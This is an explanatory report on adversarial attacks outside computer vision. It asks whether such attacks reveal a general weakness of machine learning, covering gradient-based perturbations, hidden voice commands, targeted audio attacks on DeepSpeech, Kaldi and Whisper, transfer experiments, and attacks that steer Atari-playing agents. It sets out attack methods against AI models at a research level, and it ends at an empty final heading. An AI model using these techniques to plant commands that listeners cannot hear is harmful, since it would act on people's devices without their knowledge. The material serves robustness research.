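# Adversarial attacks outside computer vision, and whether they show a general weakness of machine learning

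## What is an adversarial example, and why was it taken for a flaw of computer vision?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and gives a score to each category on a list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the right category usually gets the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a trained system give a wrong output, one that a competent human would not give. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, on the data-science site KDnuggets, shows the standard example, a photograph of a panda. A classifier labels the original a panda with 60% confidence. After the attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern, the classifier labels the picture a gibbon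 with 99% confidence. The pattern is so weak that it disappears when the picture is saved in the ordinary 8-bit format.

Definitions differ on how close the altered input must stay to an ordinary one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) asks for similarity to an original sample, by some measure of distance. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, ask that the input resemble a valid one to human eyes. Both conditions suit images such as the panda, but they fit badly where there is no original to compare with, as when the attacker is an opponent choosing moves in a game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that closeness mattered for security. They could not see why an error near a clean input differs in kind from any other error an attacker can provoke. The wider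 definition likewise does not require closeness. A loose enough definition would make every system count as vulnerable, but the clause about the competent human prevents this.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Calling a system vulnerable means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to get. Some attackers can alter every pixel of an image, while others are tightly constrained. Someone disguising a computer virus, for example, has to keep it working, so they add code that never runs. The attacks discussed here all change the inputs to a trained system. Corrupting the training data, called poisoning, is a separate subject.

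An attacker with white-box access can see the network's weights. One with grey-box access cannot see the weights but can run the network on chosen inputs, and one with black-box access sees only the system's final behaviour. Papers use these labels differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls an attacker grey-box if he knows the kind of learning algorithm but neither its training data nor its weights, and applies "black-box" to attackers who can send queries and read the scores that come back. Two success rates reported under the same label may therefore describe attackers of quite different strength.

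White-box access makes the attack easy because the attacker can adapt the method used to train the model. In training, the algorithm holds a picture of a banana fixed and computes, for every weight, how the banana score would change if that weight rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient, and the algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that raises the score. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2015) points out that an attacker can use the same code. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels, and nudges each pixel to raise the score of any chosen category.

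Keeping a model's weights secret is a weak defence against adversarial examples. An attacker can train his own model for the same task, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on the system he cannot see. When an attack built against one system succeeds on another, this is called transfer. It does not happen every time, but it happens often enough to make secrecy unreliable. Lipton, in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, argued roughly that a spammer can see which of his emails get through, but is unlikely ever to get hold of Google's filter and optimise against it. Goodfellow listed the belief that secrecy solves the problem among the myths about adversarial examples.

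### Discovery, and the linear calculation

Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013. They treated it as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make the network assign it a different, chosen label while keeping it a valid picture. A standard numerical method found such changes reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

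Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recalled two further results of that work. The same altered picture often fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from a different part of the data. Softmax regression failed too, although it is only a set of weighted sums with none of the layers that make a network deep. The first result, called transfer, is hard to explain if adversarial examples are ordinary bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, points out that nobody would expect several hastily written programs to share the same bug. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) infers from transfer that the vulnerability is systematic in modern deep networks and not just a defect of implementation. The inference is reasonable, but the softmax result had already shown that the vulnerability is not limited to deep networks.

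Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation that fits in a few lines. Suppose that a system computes its score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. The attacker adds a small change η to the input, with no entry of η larger than ε. The score then moves by w · η. He gets the most out of his allowance by pushing an input up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, so that η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by

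ε × m × n

Even when no input changes by more than ε, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

If 10,000 inputs each move by 0.01 and the weights have an average size of 0.1, the score can shift by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the weights are all about that size, each change moves the score by only about 0.001. A shift of 10 is very large for most classifiers. Where a logistic function turns the score into a probability, as is common, moving from −5 to +5 raises the probability of a category from 0.7% to 99.3%.

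Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each of the 10,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 0.1, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This is why a system can handle noisy pictures and still fail under attack. How well it does on ordinary inputs (its average-case performance) gives little information about how well it does on the inputs most harmful to it (its worst-case performance).

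Karpathy reduced the example to a size that can be checked by hand. His classifier has ten inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. It gives one set of input values a score of −3, which makes the probability of the category about 5%. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 5 to the score and raises the probability to 88%. These changes have to be fairly large because there are only ten inputs. A photograph has tens of thousands, so an attacker can make each change far smaller.

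The same argument applies when the inputs are word counts, samples of a sound wave or the joint angles of a robot, as long as there are many inputs and an attacker can change each of them slightly. A sentence does not meet the second condition, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". The argument therefore shows that an attack does not require an image, but it leaves open whether every other kind of input is vulnerable in the same way.

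Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough for the same reasoning to apply. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and Goodfellow's team counted the LSTM, a component of networks that process sequences, among those parts. If the team was right, a crude attack that treats the whole network as linear should work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, η = ε sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the cost that training is meant to reduce and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input.

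The attack made a softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of altered digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by changing pixel values by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same limit, a deep network of a type called maxout got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version got 87.15% of small colour photographs wrong with changes of up to 0.1. The attack also raised the error rate of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, from 1.6% to 99% when telling 3s from 7s. A change of 0.25 is visible, unlike the one to the panda, but people can still read the digits easily.

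The linear account predicts these results, but other accounts can also explain them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a rival account by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that networks pick up fine patterns that people overlook but that do predict the right label in the data. Their best evidence is that a network trained only on adversarial examples, with labels that look wrong to a person, did well on ordinary pictures. This view attributes much of the problem to the data, so it gives more support than the linear calculation does to the suspicion that image data are special.

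Goodfellow and colleagues did not think the weakness was inevitable. A deep network, unlike a weighted sum, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require it to. Their remedy was adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks, updated as the system changes, so that it learns to withstand them. This cut the maxout network's error rate under the fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from choosing the worst changes rather than from adding variety. When the improved network still made an error, its average confidence was 81.4%.

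Wiyatno and colleagues recount that researchers at first believed adversarial training of this kind held up even against white-box attackers. Researchers then found that part of its apparent strength came from gradient masking, meaning that the defence had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors, and other attacks still found them. Many years later, *Position (2025)*, a paper on the state of the field, calls robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved and treats it as one of the easy "toy" problems.

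### Why images drew the blame

In 2015, someone who had read only the headlines could still honestly blame computer vision. The best-known demonstrations used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and so look for the same local pattern everywhere in it. These networks had just made image recognition work, and by some benchmarks they matched people. Most language models now use the transformer, a design that learns how much each part of an input should influence every other part, but it did not yet exist.

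Pictures also suit the attack unusually well. They are continuous, in the sense that a pixel can become very slightly darker, and a photograph of ordinary size gives the attacker more than 100,000 numbers to change, so both conditions of the linear calculation hold. Pictures also make the attack easy to demonstrate, because a reader can see at once that the two pandas look the same. With a table of medical measurements, the reader would have to trust someone else's judgment that two rows mean the same thing.

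Researchers then published mostly on images, where attacks were easiest to demonstrate. Wiyatno and colleagues wrote in 2019 that adversarial examples had been studied most in vision, though they knew of cases in speech, text and computer security. In 2015, Karpathy had given a simpler reason for the focus on images, that pictures are fun to look at. Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers dated the whole field to the work on deep image networks, although attacks on spam filters went back to 2004. A count of papers from these years would therefore have made the flaw seem specific to vision, whether or not it was.

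### Four narrow readings

"A flaw of computer vision" can mean several things. This report uses "the narrow-defect reading" for the view that adversarial vulnerability is a local flaw of some kind of system, not a general property of machine learning. This view has at least four versions, which attribute the flaw to different causes and so rule out different observations. The four versions are categories made for analysis, and no group of researchers in the 2010s sorted itself this way.

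| Version | What it blames | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Image data | Comparable attacks on systems that take in text, speech or plain measurements |
| Architecture | One kind of network, usually the convolutional one | Comparable attacks on systems of another design, and transfer to them |
| Classifier | One-shot classification | An agent that acts over many steps, or plans ahead, and still fails reliably under attack |
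| Capability | Immature systems | Such failures in a system at or above human skill in its task |

A single experiment rarely tests all four versions. Fooling a text classifier would count against the modality version but not the classifier version. An attack on a game-playing agent that processes the screen with a convolutional network would count against only the classifier version.

The best-documented version of this view blamed the architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that people had often read the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Lipton described a wave of similar press coverage and answered with the example of a logistic regression on thousands of features, which need not be pixels. Changing one numerical feature far enough flips the answer, and a person who looks at only a few features at a time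 may not notice. He granted that this is not quite the image case, since pixel values have fixed limits. Goodfellow's list of myths includes the claim that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. He replied that his group had fooled every model it had tested, including nearest neighbour, which merely looks up the most similar stored examples.

All of these reports come from opponents of the view, but Piekniewski (2016), a researcher, stated it first-hand in a blog post, *Adversarial red flag*. He accepted that adversarial examples carry over between networks with different architectures, and concluded that the whole family of networks was at fault. He blamed their feedforward design, in which signals run from input to output with no loops back. He thought this property both made the networks trainable and caused the adversarial problem, and he suggested that the field might be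 "on a wrong path with vision altogether". He was promoting a different design that was recurrent throughout, meaning that it had such loops.

The evidence from linear classifiers does not refute him, because a weighted sum is also feedforward. It rules out depth and convolution as the cause, but his claim has to be tested on recurrent networks. He and Goodfellow's group made opposite predictions about those networks, since the group had included the LSTM, which is recurrent, among the nearly linear designs. He also argued that the optical illusions that fool people look nothing like the patterns that fool networks. This is reasonable evidence that the networks were far from human vision, but it does not show that feedforward design was the reason.

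A 2018 guess by the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, comes closest to stating the capability version. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who had predicted that learned functions would keep "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the intended labelling, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano replied that classifying all perturbed pictures correctly probably takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training (deliberately training the network against attacks) would probably work. He expected robustness from size, data and adversarial training together, which is much more careful than claiming that a system becomes safe merely by getting good at its task, as the capability version does.

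There were reasons at the time to doubt that stronger claim. *SoK*, a 2016 survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, drew on the standard theory of learning from examples, whose guarantees concern the expected error, averaged over inputs as they naturally occur. A system can therefore score 100% and still be wrong on inputs that practically never occur naturally, and an attacker can supply exactly those. A small measurement in Karpathy's experiment also supports this doubt. Among his linear classifiers for ImageNet, the ones with smoother weights were harder to fool but less accurate, at 1.6% against 3.0% for his best model. Such low accuracies make this weak evidence about skilled systems, and he did not claim to know whether the pattern holds for deep networks.

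The view that only classifiers are vulnerable is harder to attribute, because no author seems to have stated it in print. Papernot and colleagues observed that security research had so far dealt mostly with supervised learning, especially classification, but they wrote that the same issues were "just as relevant" for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. Few people had studied other systems in these years, and a reader could easily have mistaken the lack of research for evidence that those systems were safe.

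Much the same holds for the modality version, which treats the flaw as specific to images and is closest to the phrase "a flaw of computer vision". The clearest sign before 2020 that anyone believed it is a post by Karpathy denying it. He wrote that his most important point was that the results are "not specific to images, ConvNets", and he attributed the contrary belief to confusion among laymen. He named speech recognition as another field with the same core flaw, but his own experiments all used images. Piekniewski wrote about vision throughout but blamed the network, not the pixels. People later recalled that everybody had thought of it as an image problem. They may be right, but they do not name anyone who argued for that view at the time. The view's prediction is still clear enough to test on other kinds of input.

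## Can speech recognisers be made to hear words that people do not?

A recording, like a photograph, is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each of them slightly. But a speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence rather than the single label an image classifier gives. If adversarial examples depend on something specific to images, they should be rare or weak in audio.

### From sound wave to text

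Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech shows how speech recognisers worked in 2018. The recording gives the height of the sound wave 16,000 times a second, so ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 numbers, called samples. The first stage cuts the wave into short frames, 50 to the second, and computes how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then adjusts these strengths roughly as the human ear does, giving more weight to the range of speech, and reduces each frame to a few numbers, its spectral features. Engineers wrote the formulas for this stage, and training does not change them. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR), points out that most image classifiers have no such stage and work on raw pixels.

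A recurrent network then processes the frames in order, passing information from each frame to the next. For every frame, it assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a blank symbol. People speak at different speeds, so nobody knows in advance which frames belong to which letter. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. With the blank written as a dash, "aab--b" becomes "abb".

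Many sequences of symbols, called alignments, reduce to the same phrase. Three frames can spell "ab" in five ways: aab, abb, ab-, a-b and -ab. Suppose that in every frame the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4, "b" 0.4 and the blank 0.2. The first two alignments then have a probability of 0.064 each and the other three 0.032 each, so the phrase "ab" has a probability of 0.224. In general,

Pr(phrase) = the sum, over all its alignments, of the product of the frame probabilities

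CTC loss = −log Pr(phrase)

Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript. An attacker can substitute a phrase of their choice and use the gradient to change the samples of the recording, as with the pixels of an image. In the last step of recognition, a decoder searches for the most probable phrase. It may take the most likely symbol in each frame (greedy decoding) or keep several candidate phrases as it searches (beam search).

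### Garbled commands

The first attacks sounded garbled rather than like ordinary speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) converted spoken commands to spectral features and then back into sound. This discards much of the information that people rely on but the recogniser does not use. The team played the results through loudspeakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's recogniser, with background noise in the room. The phones recognised 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while online workers understood 41% of the garbled commands and 81% of the normal ones.

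Those averages include one command for which the attack worked and one for which it failed. Phones recognised the garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, and people 22% of the time. Phones recognised the garbled "call 911" only 40% of the time, while people recognised it 94% of the time, more often than the normal version. The researchers had picked a recording that they thought was unintelligible. They suspected that knowing the command makes it hard for an attacker to judge what a stranger will understand, and that Americans may be primed to recognise this phrase.

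Their second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and generated the sound from scratch. It targeted the sequence of speech sounds that Sphinx needed to recognise a command, making each sound far shorter than a person would. Sphinx recognised the command 82 times out of 100 when it was played through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. People made 377 attempts to transcribe such commands, and only one captured the meaning. When the team placed a garbled command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

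This version of Sphinx contained no neural network. It compared features with statistical descriptions of each speech sound, so the result is direct evidence against the view that adversarial examples come from a defect specific to neural networks. The failure differs from the panda example, however, because the sound does not resemble ordinary speech. It counts as an adversarial example only because a competent listener would hear noise where Sphinx recognised a command. The attack was also laborious, taking 32 hours to make one command in a quiet room for one particular loudspeaker.

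### A chosen phrase inside an ordinary recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, produced the closer analogue of the panda. Until then the best attack of this kind on a recogniser could only reach phrases that sounded like the original, and its inventors had concluded that speech was much harder to attack than vision. Carlini and Wagner wanted DeepSpeech to transcribe any recording as any phrase. With x for the recording, δ for the change, C for the transcription and t for the attacker's phrase, they posed the problem as

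minimise dB_x(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

The quantity dB_x(δ) compares the loudest sample of the change with the loudest sample of the recording, in decibels:

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x), where dB(x) = max_i 20 log₁₀(x_i)

A change quieter than the recording has a negative decibel value. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in peak amplitude, so the change's peak is a tenth of the recording's at −20 dB and a hundredth at −40 dB.

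The condition C(x + δ) = t is either met or not, so it gives an optimiser no useful gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with the CTC loss for the phrase t. They minimised this loss together with the size of the change, and lowered the limit on the change's loudness step by step until they found no further solution. They computed the gradient through the network and the hand-designed feature extraction back to the individual audio samples.

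In 2018, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe each one as ten different wrong phrases. Every attempt produced the exact target phrase. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the added sound typically peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak amplitude, with a range from 18% (−15 dB) to 0.6% (−45 dB). A refined loss function lowered the mean to −38 dB, but these examples reliably fooled only the greedy decoder. The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, at −20 dB, and embed 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, at −18 dB. The easiest attack was making the transcript empty, which took a change below −45 dB.

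These attacks were white-box, and the researchers fed the altered files directly into the recogniser. Adding random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech was enough to stop the recogniser from producing the attacker's phrase. For the attack to work despite such noise, the alteration had to be about 10 dB louder, and for it to work after MP3 compression, about 15 dB louder. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

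The main result contradicts the modality version if that version attributes the weakness to image data alone. A defender could instead attribute it to continuous signals in general. This is somewhat plausible for speech, because the features of a recording, laid out by time and frequency, form something like a picture. A successful attack on text, which is not a continuous signal, would count against this explanation.

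DeepSpeech uses LSTMs, which are recurrent, and the attacks still fooled it every time. In the dispute about recurrent networks, Goodfellow's group would have expected this result, and it weakens Piekniewski's claim that feedforward design is to blame. It doesn't quite refute him, because he could reply that he wanted recurrence throughout the network, while DeepSpeech's loops run only from one moment to the next.

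Results on speech also weakened the group's linear explanation. When Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, it could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first but soon levelled off, still far too high to produce the target. They attributed this to the spectral features and the many rounds of LSTM computation, which make the output nonlinear in the input. A method that takes many small steps, correcting its direction each time, did produce the phrase. Near-linearity alone can therefore explain some errors in speech recognition, but not transcripts that match a phrase the attacker chose.

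### Below the threshold of hearing

The decibel level of the loudest sample is a poor guide to what people notice. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard sound that people won't hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used MP3's model of hearing to decide where they could hide added sound.

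The attack targeted Kaldi, a toolkit that combines a neural network with an older statistical decoder. The researchers believed, from a partial look inside an Amazon Echo, that the device used Kaldi too. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second file. It was less accurate when the changes to the audio had to be hard to hear. After 500 steps of optimisation with no limit on how audible the changes could be, about 2% of the words in the attacker's text came out wrong. With strict limits, the error rate was 138%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. With up to 5,000 steps, at least 91% of attempts succeeded even under the strict limits.

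Twenty-two listeners transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproofed room. Their error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody made out the hidden text. In a second test, listeners compared the versions side by side and usually rated the original higher. Attentive listeners could therefore often notice the alteration when they had the original for comparison, although it did not make the speech harder to understand.

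Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Google's Lingvo recogniser. Instead of using CTC, Lingvo encodes the recording with one network and writes the transcript with a second, which attends to the relevant parts of the recording. Lingvo produced the exact target sentence in all 1,000 attempts, whereas it got 58.6% of sentences entirely right on the unaltered recordings.

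The team then put three questions to listeners wearing headphones:

| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is it identical to the original? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which of the two is the original? (share choosing correctly) | 50% by chance | 66% | 82% |

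Someone who hears a single clip has practically no chance of noticing the masked attack, since the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. Listeners can notice the attack more easily if they compare the clip with the original, but few victims could do that.

The masked examples never worked when played in simulated rooms, where the attacker could not predict the echoes exactly. Qin and colleagues trained new ones across 1,000 simulated rooms, and about half of these fooled the recogniser, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean recordings. The team did not get them to work through a real loudspeaker. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks on Kaldi that did work over the air, in rooms unknown to the attacker, even where the loudspeaker had no direct line to the microphone.

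### Why an attack on one recogniser seldom works on another

So far, attacking speech recognisers looks much like attacking vision systems, but with a more awkward pipeline. The clearest difference appears when attackers lack the target network's weights and must rely on transfer, where an attack built on one network also works on another. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech networks on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. They selected 98 recordings that all the networks transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter them so that a network would hear one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting attacks made another network produce the intended phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

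The team also trained more networks with the same seed. These still differed slightly, because graphics processors do not add numbers in a fixed order, and again no attacks transferred. A second attack method, which made the recogniser more confident in the false phrase, produced 239,968 examples, none of which transferred. Attacks transferred only when the target was very close to what the recogniser would have written anyway. When the target was the second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

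In a later paper, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, much of the same group looked for the cause. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues built a toy recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine and trained five copies of it. They changed one thing at a time, retrained, and measured how often an attack on one copy made the others output the attacker's chosen word.

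| Toy recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 42% |
| Images of digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of hand-written spectral features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

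The second row shows that attacks on pictures transferred less well than attacks on speech in the same pipeline, which counts against the idea that sound itself protects a recogniser. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team had to flatten each picture into a single line of pixels and process it with features designed for sound. Still, the large effects came from the form of the output. In their tests, an ordinary image network with ten possible labels showed 100% transfer.

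Multiplying probabilities explains much of the drop in the last row. If an attack carries over for one number 42% of the time, and four numbers succeed or fail independently, all four should carry over in 0.42⁴ of cases, or about 3%, close to the 4% the team measured. For a sentence of fifteen words, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Independence is a rough assumption, and a real recogniser differs from the toy in other ways, but the near-zero rates need not mean that two recognisers share no weaknesses. The tests also counted a success only when every word came out as the attacker wanted, whereas many of the famous transfer results in vision counted any wrong label.

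Speaker identification systems can be used to test this explanation, because they process sound much as speech recognisers do but output a single name. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues note that other researchers had made targeted attacks transfer between these systems.

The percentages above come only from a toy system too simple for practical use, so they do not show how much each cause matters in a full-size recogniser. When the researchers made the same changes to DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed. It also stayed at 0% for a large recogniser without a recurrent network. The researchers attribute this to the size of the models and the complexity of the training data, which is plausible.

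Other researchers thought the attacks were at fault. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the examples failed to transfer because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It cites an attack hidden in songs and made robust to random noise, which transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek, a commercial recogniser. The two explanations are compatible, since louder and more robust examples also transferred better in the DeepSpeech experiments.

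One family of attacks exploits the recogniser's first stage, which computes features of the sound using formulas that engineers wrote. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden commands that did not depend on knowing a particular model or microphone. Recognisers compute similar features, so sounds that yield the same features work on many of them. These attacks could produce a chosen command that people heard as noise, or clean-sounding speech that was transcribed as rubbish, but not clean-sounding speech with a chosen transcript. They are weaker evidence that learning itself is at fault, because the shared weakness lies partly in the hand-written formulas.

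Speech recognisers of this generation therefore add little to the argument that the transfer of attacks between models points to a common cause. They also do not support the view that the weakness is confined to vision, since an attacker with DeepSpeech's weights could make it produce any transcript they chose. They do cast doubt on the stronger claim that separately trained systems must share the same failures.

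### Whisper and other large recognisers

Since these experiments, many recognisers have come to use self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns the patterns of speech from recordings without transcripts. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and the closely related *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* report that targeted attacks transfer between self-supervised recognisers, and describe these models as unusually vulnerable to such transfer. These results go against the prediction in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability* that real recognisers would continue to resist targeted transfer because the features that blocked it also made them accurate.

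OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a transformer that writes its transcript piece by piece and does not use CTC. It copes well with background noise and with recordings unlike its training data. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) showed that this robustness does not extend to noise chosen by an attacker. White-box attacks fooled every size of Whisper on a large majority of inputs, some by corrupting the transcript and others by replacing it with a sentence the attacker chose. Whisper resisted the first kind no better than earlier recognisers did. Attacking language detection was also an easy way to degrade the multilingual versions.

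Whisper can also be silenced, as Carlini and Wagner easily did with DeepSpeech. It ends each transcript by producing an end-of-text marker. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that one short piece of sound, the same for every recording, could trigger this marker early, so that the rest of the speech was left out of the transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirmed the effect and found that, on the smaller models, the sound could be made harder to hear while remaining mostly effective. This attack has a practical advantage over the 2018 method because it needs no separate computation for each victim's speech.

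Two papers from June 2026 seem at first to disagree about whether attacks transfer to Whisper. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) built attacks on self-supervised recognisers that use CTC. The attacks transferred substantially within that family, but not to Whisper-small, one of the smaller versions of Whisper. Across four attack methods and twelve configurations, its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%, and the average increase for each method was between 0.33 and 0.54 points. This failure is more informative than the one with DeepSpeech, because any added mistake would have counted here, and there were hardly any.

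*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that attacks built on Whisper-small also worked on a smaller and a larger Whisper model, and on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two self-supervised recognisers that use CTC. The method alters learned features of the speech rather than the samples of the wave, then uses another network to rebuild the sound.

Both results can be right. Attacks often transfer in one direction only, as earlier research on images had found, and an attack on features may exploit something that different recognisers share, while an attack on the raw wave does not. However, rebuilding a recording is a less restricted change than adding faint noise, so much depends on whether people still hear the same words. The researchers tested this by having participants transcribe the altered audio.

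*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes its null result to Whisper's architecture, and does not settle how well a white-box attack could work. On its own, the result could mean that Whisper is hard to attack, or only that it differs from the recognisers on which the attacks were built. The white-box successes of 2022 suggest that the difference between recognisers is the better explanation.

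## Can reinforcement-learning agents be attacked, and does the attack need images?

Image classifiers and speech recognisers turn one input into one answer. A reinforcement-learning agent acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game, and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, which affects what it observes next. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy, which here is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability or a score. An agent might seem safer than a classifier, as the classifier version of the narrow-defect reading predicts, because one bad move rarely loses a game and a new observation soon follows.

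### Attacking a game through its screen

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that played four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent's policy took in the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The team trained the policies with three algorithms: DQN, which estimates the future reward of every action and always takes the action with the highest estimate, and TRPO and A3C, which learn the probabilities of actions directly.

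The attacker used the fast gradient sign method to alter each frame before it reached the network. The method pushes a network away from the correct answer, but game frames aren't labeled with the right move. The team therefore assumed that a well-trained policy's first choice was right, and computed the change to the frame that would most undermine that choice. With DQN, a tiny change to a frame usually doesn't affect the choice, so the gradient is zero. The team got around this by turning DQN's estimates into probabilities, solely to compute the attack, because the probabilities do shift slightly.

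In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. The usual 8-bit format stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the frame in that format would erase the change, as with the panda. Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the most effective change of this kind added a false ball below the real one. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but those from DQN tended to fail more easily.

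Huang and colleagues built attacks on one policy and tried them on another that had learned the same game. The attacks lost some strength when the policies differed only in their random starting weights, and more when they were trained with different algorithms. In most games they still lowered the score considerably, especially when the changes were larger. Attacks on a few pixels worked almost as well across algorithms. Transfer could well have been poor, because an agent produces its own training data by playing, so two agents may meet different situations and come to rely on different features, whereas two image classifiers usually learn from much the same photographs. The results fit the explanation that speech recognisers resisted transfer because of the form of their output, since an Atari policy picks from a short list of actions and any bad move helped the attacker.

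An attacker does not need to interfere all the time. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that in Pong it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. They measured how much was at stake in each frame by the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

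Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s. When the gap exceeded a threshold, the attacker altered the frame so that the agent would take its least likely action. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the frames on average lowered the score as much as attacking every frame.

The same team also steered agents to a state chosen by the attacker. A network predicted future frames of the game from a series of actions, and a planner tried out 2,000 such series and refined the best of them. The attacker then altered the current frame to make the agent take the first planned action, and planned again from the resulting state. In three of the five games, agents reached the intended state more than 70% of the time when it was fewer than 40 steps ahead. The method did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions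 were less accurate. Getting a fresh observation at every step didn't protect these agents, because the attacker could use each one to correct its course.

Lin and colleagues noticed that A3C agents, which generally play better than DQN agents, were harder to attack in every game but Pong, and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. This only slightly supports the capability version, because the two algorithms differ in more than how well their agents play. Researchers later trained Atari agents to resist altered frames. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz found in 2023 that even the best of these agents remained susceptible.

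### The trouble with pixels

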